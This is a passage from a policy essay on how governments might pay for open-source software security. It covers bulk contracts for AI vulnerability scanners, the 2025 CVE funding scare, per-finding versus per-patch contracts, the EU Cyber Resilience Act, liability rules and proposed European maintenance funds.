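A small water company has little bargaining power with an AI company, but an agency that buys for thousands of towns and utilities can negotiate one price and help with vetting. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, is considering something similar for ordinary security tools. In August it asked companies how it might combine about $600 million a year of purchases under one contract, according to SC Media's *CISA explores single contract for cybersecurity software purchases* (2026).

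The closest trial with restricted AI models is a pilot that OpenAI announced in September with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC). The center shares threat warnings with thousands of US public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools, and helps them respond to attacks. OpenAI is giving a first group of public-sector and water system staff access to Daybreak, along with training and hands-on help confirming findings and arranging repairs. Because the pilot is part of OpenAI's $1 billion subsidy program, it may show whether small public bodies can use the tools, but not what a government should pay for them.

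The main risk is paying for access that nobody uses. If a state buys $2,000 of scanning a year for each of 1,000 towns, but only 100 of them have somebody who can act on the results, $1.8 million of the $2 million is wasted. The state could instead pay only for the scans that towns run and spend the rest on nine full-time engineers to help them. Many utilities also buy control software whose source code they cannot see. They can use a model to check their settings, but only the supplier can repair the software.

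Aspen Digital warns that giving out models without people to check the results "delivers noise without signal". A June executive order directed CISA to make security tools easier for states, local authorities and infrastructure operators to get, but easier access does not give towns money for staff. Aspen Digital also wants CISA to provide training and worked examples.

Federal money for this has been unreliable. According to Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation*, the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program was due to expire at the end of January 2026 unless Congress acted, because negotiators had left its renewal out of the annual defense bill. The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies is voluntary, and the deadlines announced under it in December cover safety teams and outside audits, not money for defenders. Two bills from July,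 the AI Kill Switch Act and the Frontier Act, would let officials restrict dangerous models but, as Aspen Digital describes them, include no money for defensive access.

Bulk contracts can also make a government dependent on one supplier. Once 1,000 towns have trained their staff on Daybreak, OpenAI could raise the price and few would leave. A contract can reduce this risk by requiring results in a format that other models can use and by reserving some purchases for rival suppliers. It should also set the price as a discount from the current list price, because an agency that had fixed the April price of Mythos for three years would have been overpaying within months.

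No contract can guarantee access if another government controls the supplier. Europe got access to Mythos only after a standoff, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), and US export controls in June cut off paying customers abroad.

### Contracts for shared code, and the CVE scare

A government can hire a nonprofit or a security firm to scan and repair shared libraries, much as Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for maintenance. Paying by the hour suits work like the PHP repair, which nobody could have priced in advance, because an engineer who spends three months on one difficult flaw still earns a wage. But a contractor paid this way has little reason to finish quickly, so the government needs somebody who knows the code, ideally a maintainer, to judge whether the work was worth the time.

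Such contracts can also end suddenly. The CVE catalog of known flaws is a public good that security tools worldwide rely on. The US nonprofit MITRE runs it with funding from CISA. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that the funding would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

The $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension*. CISA could have prevented the scare by using the option a month earlier. The service never stopped, but people lost confidence in it. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reports that rival organizations were forming to replace it. A backup catalog would be useful, but if the two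 gave the same flaw different numbers, a hospital could find it harder to tell whether it had the right patch.

CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry. The program now appears to be a protected item in CISA's budget (Brumfield, *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*). A planned amendment to the 2027 defense bill would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). According to the security company runZero, the amendment would put the US government in charge of operating the program, instead of MITRE, and create a formal board. Officials have warned that rigid rules could stop the program from adapting (DiMolfetta 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A law would make another accidental lapse less likely, but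 the catalog would still depend on one country's budget.

### Paying for findings or for accepted patches

Suppose a government has $1 million to protect a group of libraries whose maintainers can spare 5,000 unpaid hours a year between them. It can pay a contractor $500 for each finding or $4,000 for each patch the maintainers accept.

The assumptions are those of the earlier example with Mythos 5.2, in which nine in ten findings were real and each repaired flaw cost about $2,222, including about 20 hours of work. Scanning alone costs $160 per finding. Assume also that a maintainer needs two hours to judge a finished patch, and that maintainers accept 80% of them. Each accepted patch then costs the contractor

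$2,222 / 0.8 = $2,778

| | $500 per finding | $4,000 per accepted patch |
|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | 2,000 findings | 250 accepted patches |
| Contractor's cost | $320,000 | $694,000 |
| Contractor's profit | $680,000 | $306,000 |
| Maintainers' unpaid time | 5,000 hours | 625 hours |
| Flaws repaired | About 245 | 250 |
| Real flaws reported but not repaired | About 1,555 | About 60 |

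Both methods repair about the same number of flaws, but paying for findings takes eight times as much of the maintainers' time and leaves many known flaws unfixed. Competition between contractors would increase that number. If rival bids pushed the price of a finding down to $160, the government would get 6,250 findings, but the maintainers would still repair only about 245 flaws. If competition cut the price of an accepted patch to $3,000, the government would get 333 patches.

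Paying only for accepted patches puts more risk on the contractor. At $4,000 per accepted patch, the contractor loses money if maintainers accept fewer than 56% of its patches, which is about the share of flaws fixed in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot. A sensible contractor would therefore avoid abandoned libraries and flaws like PHP's, though these may be the most dangerous. A government could pay by the patch for ordinary repairs and by the hour for difficult ones.

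Paying contractors for either findings or patches gives them a reason to cheat. A contractor paid for findings can report the same flaw in several forms or exaggerate its severity. One paid for patches can split one repair into several, or have an accomplice add a flaw and then charge for removing it. An independent reviewer could group related changes and check who introduced each flaw. The government could also hold back part of the payment until the patch has passed a retest and appeared in a release.

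Maintainers should be able to earn the same fee whether they accept or reject a patch, so they have no financial reason to approve bad code. Paying them for their two hours per patch would cost $62,500 in this example.

### A promise to buy a tool that doesn't exist yet

In 2007 several governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion toward future purchases of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Drug companies would receive the money only if they supplied a suitable vaccine. A government could make a similar promise for software, such as a tool that safely tests and installs updates on old hospital equipment.

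Suppose developing the tool costs $20 million and has a 40% chance of success. A company will try only if

0.4 × R ≥ $20 million

where R is the promised revenue after running costs. The promise therefore has to be worth at least $50 million. On average, the government would pay 40% of that, or $20 million, the same as a grant covering the whole development cost. But with a grant, taxpayers lose the money if the tool fails. A company that privately puts its chances at 10% would also accept the grant but not the promise.

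In practice, the government would have to promise more than $50 million, because companies want a reward for taking risks. Small firms may be unable to raise $20 million. Officials would also have to define success years in advance, and a tool that updates the ten infusion pumps named in the contract may fail on other pumps. For ordinary scanning, a promise would probably achieve little, because AI companies already sell scanners and have customers for better ones.

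### The Cyber Resilience Act

Government purchases do not discourage companies from free riding. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers responsible for the security of the digital products they sell in the EU, including any open-source code inside them.

Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively using. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a flaw and a fuller notice within 72 hours. Most of the other duties begin in December 2027, when manufacturers will have to check the components they use, sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell the maintainers and, if it writes a fix, share it where appropriate. Fines can reach €15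 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

A router maker can still use wolfSSL without paying for it, but ignoring a flaw in it becomes more expensive. If each of the 10,000 firms in the earlier example spent four hours checking the shared library, together they would spend $4 million, twenty times the cost of the first round of security work. They would have good reason to share the cost of a single check.

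The Act allows for voluntary programs that attest to the security of open-source components. In its June 2026 technology strategy (available in the Council of the EU's document register), the European Commission promised to speed up these programs. Maintainers might charge manufacturers for an attestation, as OpenSSL does for the use of its certificate. But other firms can use a public attestation without paying, which brings back the free riding.

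Manufacturers must also keep lists of the components in their products, and authorities can ask to see them. The Commission wants to use these lists to identify the open-source software whose failure would expose Europe most, with help from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, such as foundations that support software intended for commercial use. The Next Web explains that stewards must have a cybersecurity policy, report actively exploited flaws and cooperate with authorities, but face no penalties. The Act does not cover volunteers who share code without making a business of it.

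Manufacturers may still try to pass their work on to those volunteers. If 100 companies each send a maintainer a security questionnaire that takes an hour to answer, answering them all takes 100 hours, enough time to review and repair five flaws. The Act doesn't oblige volunteers to answer, and a maintainer could reasonably ask to be paid for it.

Compliance will cost small manufacturers proportionately more. If checking a product costs €50,000, that is 5% of sales for a company that sells €1 million a year and 0.005% for one that sells €1 billion. Shared attestations would help small firms most, because these firms could avoid paying for a full check of each component.

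The Act would have done little about outdated PHP servers. It covers products, so it doesn't require a shop that runs its own website on an old version of PHP to update it.

### Liability for customers' losses

Liability makes a company pay for losses that it could otherwise leave to its customers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software in products sold from December 9, 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and some lost data, but businesses cannot use the directive to recover their own losses. It excludes open-source software supplied outside business activity, so an injured person would claim against the company that put that software in its product.

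In the earlier example, the cloud company stopped after one $200,000 round of security work. Suppose attacks cost its customers four times what they cost the company. If the company had to pay for those losses too, the first round would save it $1.5 million instead of $300,000, and it would buy three rounds.

Three rounds would still be too few. If every firm's customers suffer losses in the same proportion, the group should buy nine rounds, up from six when only the firms' own losses counted. A smaller firm still has no reason to spend $200,000 to save $5,000. Liability makes each firm value security more, but it does not stop firms from waiting for each other to pay.

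Where liability depends on carelessness, cheap AI scans may change what courts expect. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a party is careless if it skips a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the chance of a loss and L its size. If a search costs $150, and leaving a flaw in place has a 0.1% chance of costing customers $1 million, the expected loss is $1,000, so skipping the search looks careless. But a search alone prevents nothing. Adding about $2,000 for review and repair reverses the answer.

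The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for insecure products while sparing the open-source developers whose code they use. Congress has not passed such a law. Without the exemption, a volunteer who faced a lawsuit over a free library would probably stop publishing it. Companies might respond to liability by hiding what they know about flaws, unless the law gave some protection to those that looked for flaws and fixed them promptly.

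### Making suppliers contribute

Constantin reported that after the PHP emergency, the PHP Foundation called on companies that use the language to fund its security. In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, Quintin (2026) wrote that corporations should contribute money and people. Companies can ignore these requests for the same reasons as before, but governments have more influence over their own suppliers.

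*Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that Germany is spending €108 million over four years on a PHP system for federal websites, while the PHP Foundation received $730,534 in 2025. A small change in purchasing rules could make a large difference, although Bergmann does not use these figures to argue that PHP deserves better treatment. If suppliers had to pass 1% of the contract to the projects they relied on, they would contribute €270,000 a year. That is more than a third of the foundation's 2025 income, although other projects would deserve a share.

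Because every bidder would face the same requirement, a company that contributes would not lose the contract to a cheaper bidder that doesn't. The government would probably pay most of the cost through higher bids, but the money would go to maintenance without a separate grant program. Foucard argues in *Funding the Commons, Rewarding Contributors* that public purchasing should reward suppliers that contribute. Foucard represents the TYPO3 Association, whose open-source website software would benefit from such a rule.

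A badly written requirement could make more work for volunteers. If officials count code changes, a supplier can send hundreds of trivial ones, and a maintainer has to read them all. Officials should instead count money or working hours that the project has agreed to accept. Small suppliers could pay into a common fund to avoid negotiating with dozens of projects.

EU law may not encourage this. The Commission's proposed Public Procurement Act recognizes open-source software as a way to promote innovation but not resilience, according to FSFE's *Public Procurement Act* (2026). FSFE, which campaigns for such software, wants lawmakers to change the proposal. As written, it might do more to help a city buy a new open-source product than maintain an old software library. The Commission also plans guidance on buying open source, but its official Gemma Carolillo said at a November summit that "we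 cannot buy resilience", according to NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026). Skills and long-term maintenance have to exist before a government can contract for them.

### A levy on commercial users

A levy would also reach companies that never bid for public contracts. Many European countries charge one on storage and copying devices to compensate musicians and other rights holders. No country appears to have a levy that funds open-source security.

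The levy could be set at a very low rate. FSFE's *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026) puts annual spending on proprietary software and services at €264 billion. At 20 cents per €1,000, the levy would raise about €53 million a year. No company could free ride by refusing to pay, and volunteers would owe nothing because they have no sales.

A levy would charge a careful company the same rate as a careless one, so it would not give either a reason to improve its own products. A company that already employs maintainers would pay twice unless it could deduct their wages. A finance ministry might also spend the money on something else. Fund managers would have to decide which projects get paid, and if they used download counts, maintainers could inflate the counts by splitting one package into ten. The levy would work best alongside rules like the Cyber Resilience Act, which make companies responsible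 for their own products.

### A European fund

European organizations have proposed a shared maintenance fund that would not need a new levy. In OpenForum Europe's *Public Letter* (2026), signers including GitHub, Red Hat and Mercedes-Benz ask for an EU Sovereign Tech Fund of at least €350 million over seven years. According to OpenForum Europe, that figure comes from a 2025 feasibility study that GitHub helped to fund. The minimum works out to €50 million a year, which would pay about 250 full-time people at €100 an hour. GitHub and Red Hat both depend on open source, so the fund would take over some costs that they might otherwise have to share.

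The Commission's June strategy partly answers this request with an Open Source Maintenance Instrument for the upkeep of essential components. The whole strategy would need about €2 billion of public and private money over seven years, but that also covers training, new software and help for start-ups. Europe's proposed €50 billion Sovereign Tech Equity Fund has a similar name but is for AI and quantum technology, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*. Because an equity fund buys shares in companies, it could not invest in a volunteer-run software library, which has no shares to sell.

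A pilot of the maintenance fund has begun with money from the EU and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency. The agency is working with the Digital Commons EDIC, a consortium of member states. The agency's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, which was open until November 30, asked developers which projects matter most and what problems they face, but they could not use it to apply for money.

A country can gain from paying for some security work alone, though its taxpayers may object to funding patches that the whole world can use for free. In the earlier example, a country with 5% of the benefits would save $515,000 from the first $200,000 round of work and $257,500 from the second, so it should pay for two rounds. A group of countries with 20% of the benefits should pay for four, which is still fewer than the ideal six.

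Pooling money therefore brings funding closer to the right amount, but countries can free ride too. A consortium like the Digital Commons EDIC needs at least three member states, and its budget comes mainly from its members' contributions, according to Open Future's *DC-EDIC as an anchor for Digital Commons stewardship* (2026). A state that stays out gets the same patches without paying. The EU's common budget avoids this within Europe because every member state contributes to it.

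Politicians may want to limit the money to European developers to keep more of the benefit in Europe. That limit would leave European hospitals exposed to flaws in libraries maintained elsewhere. The pilot's survey sensibly accepts projects developed anywhere, provided they matter to EU countries.
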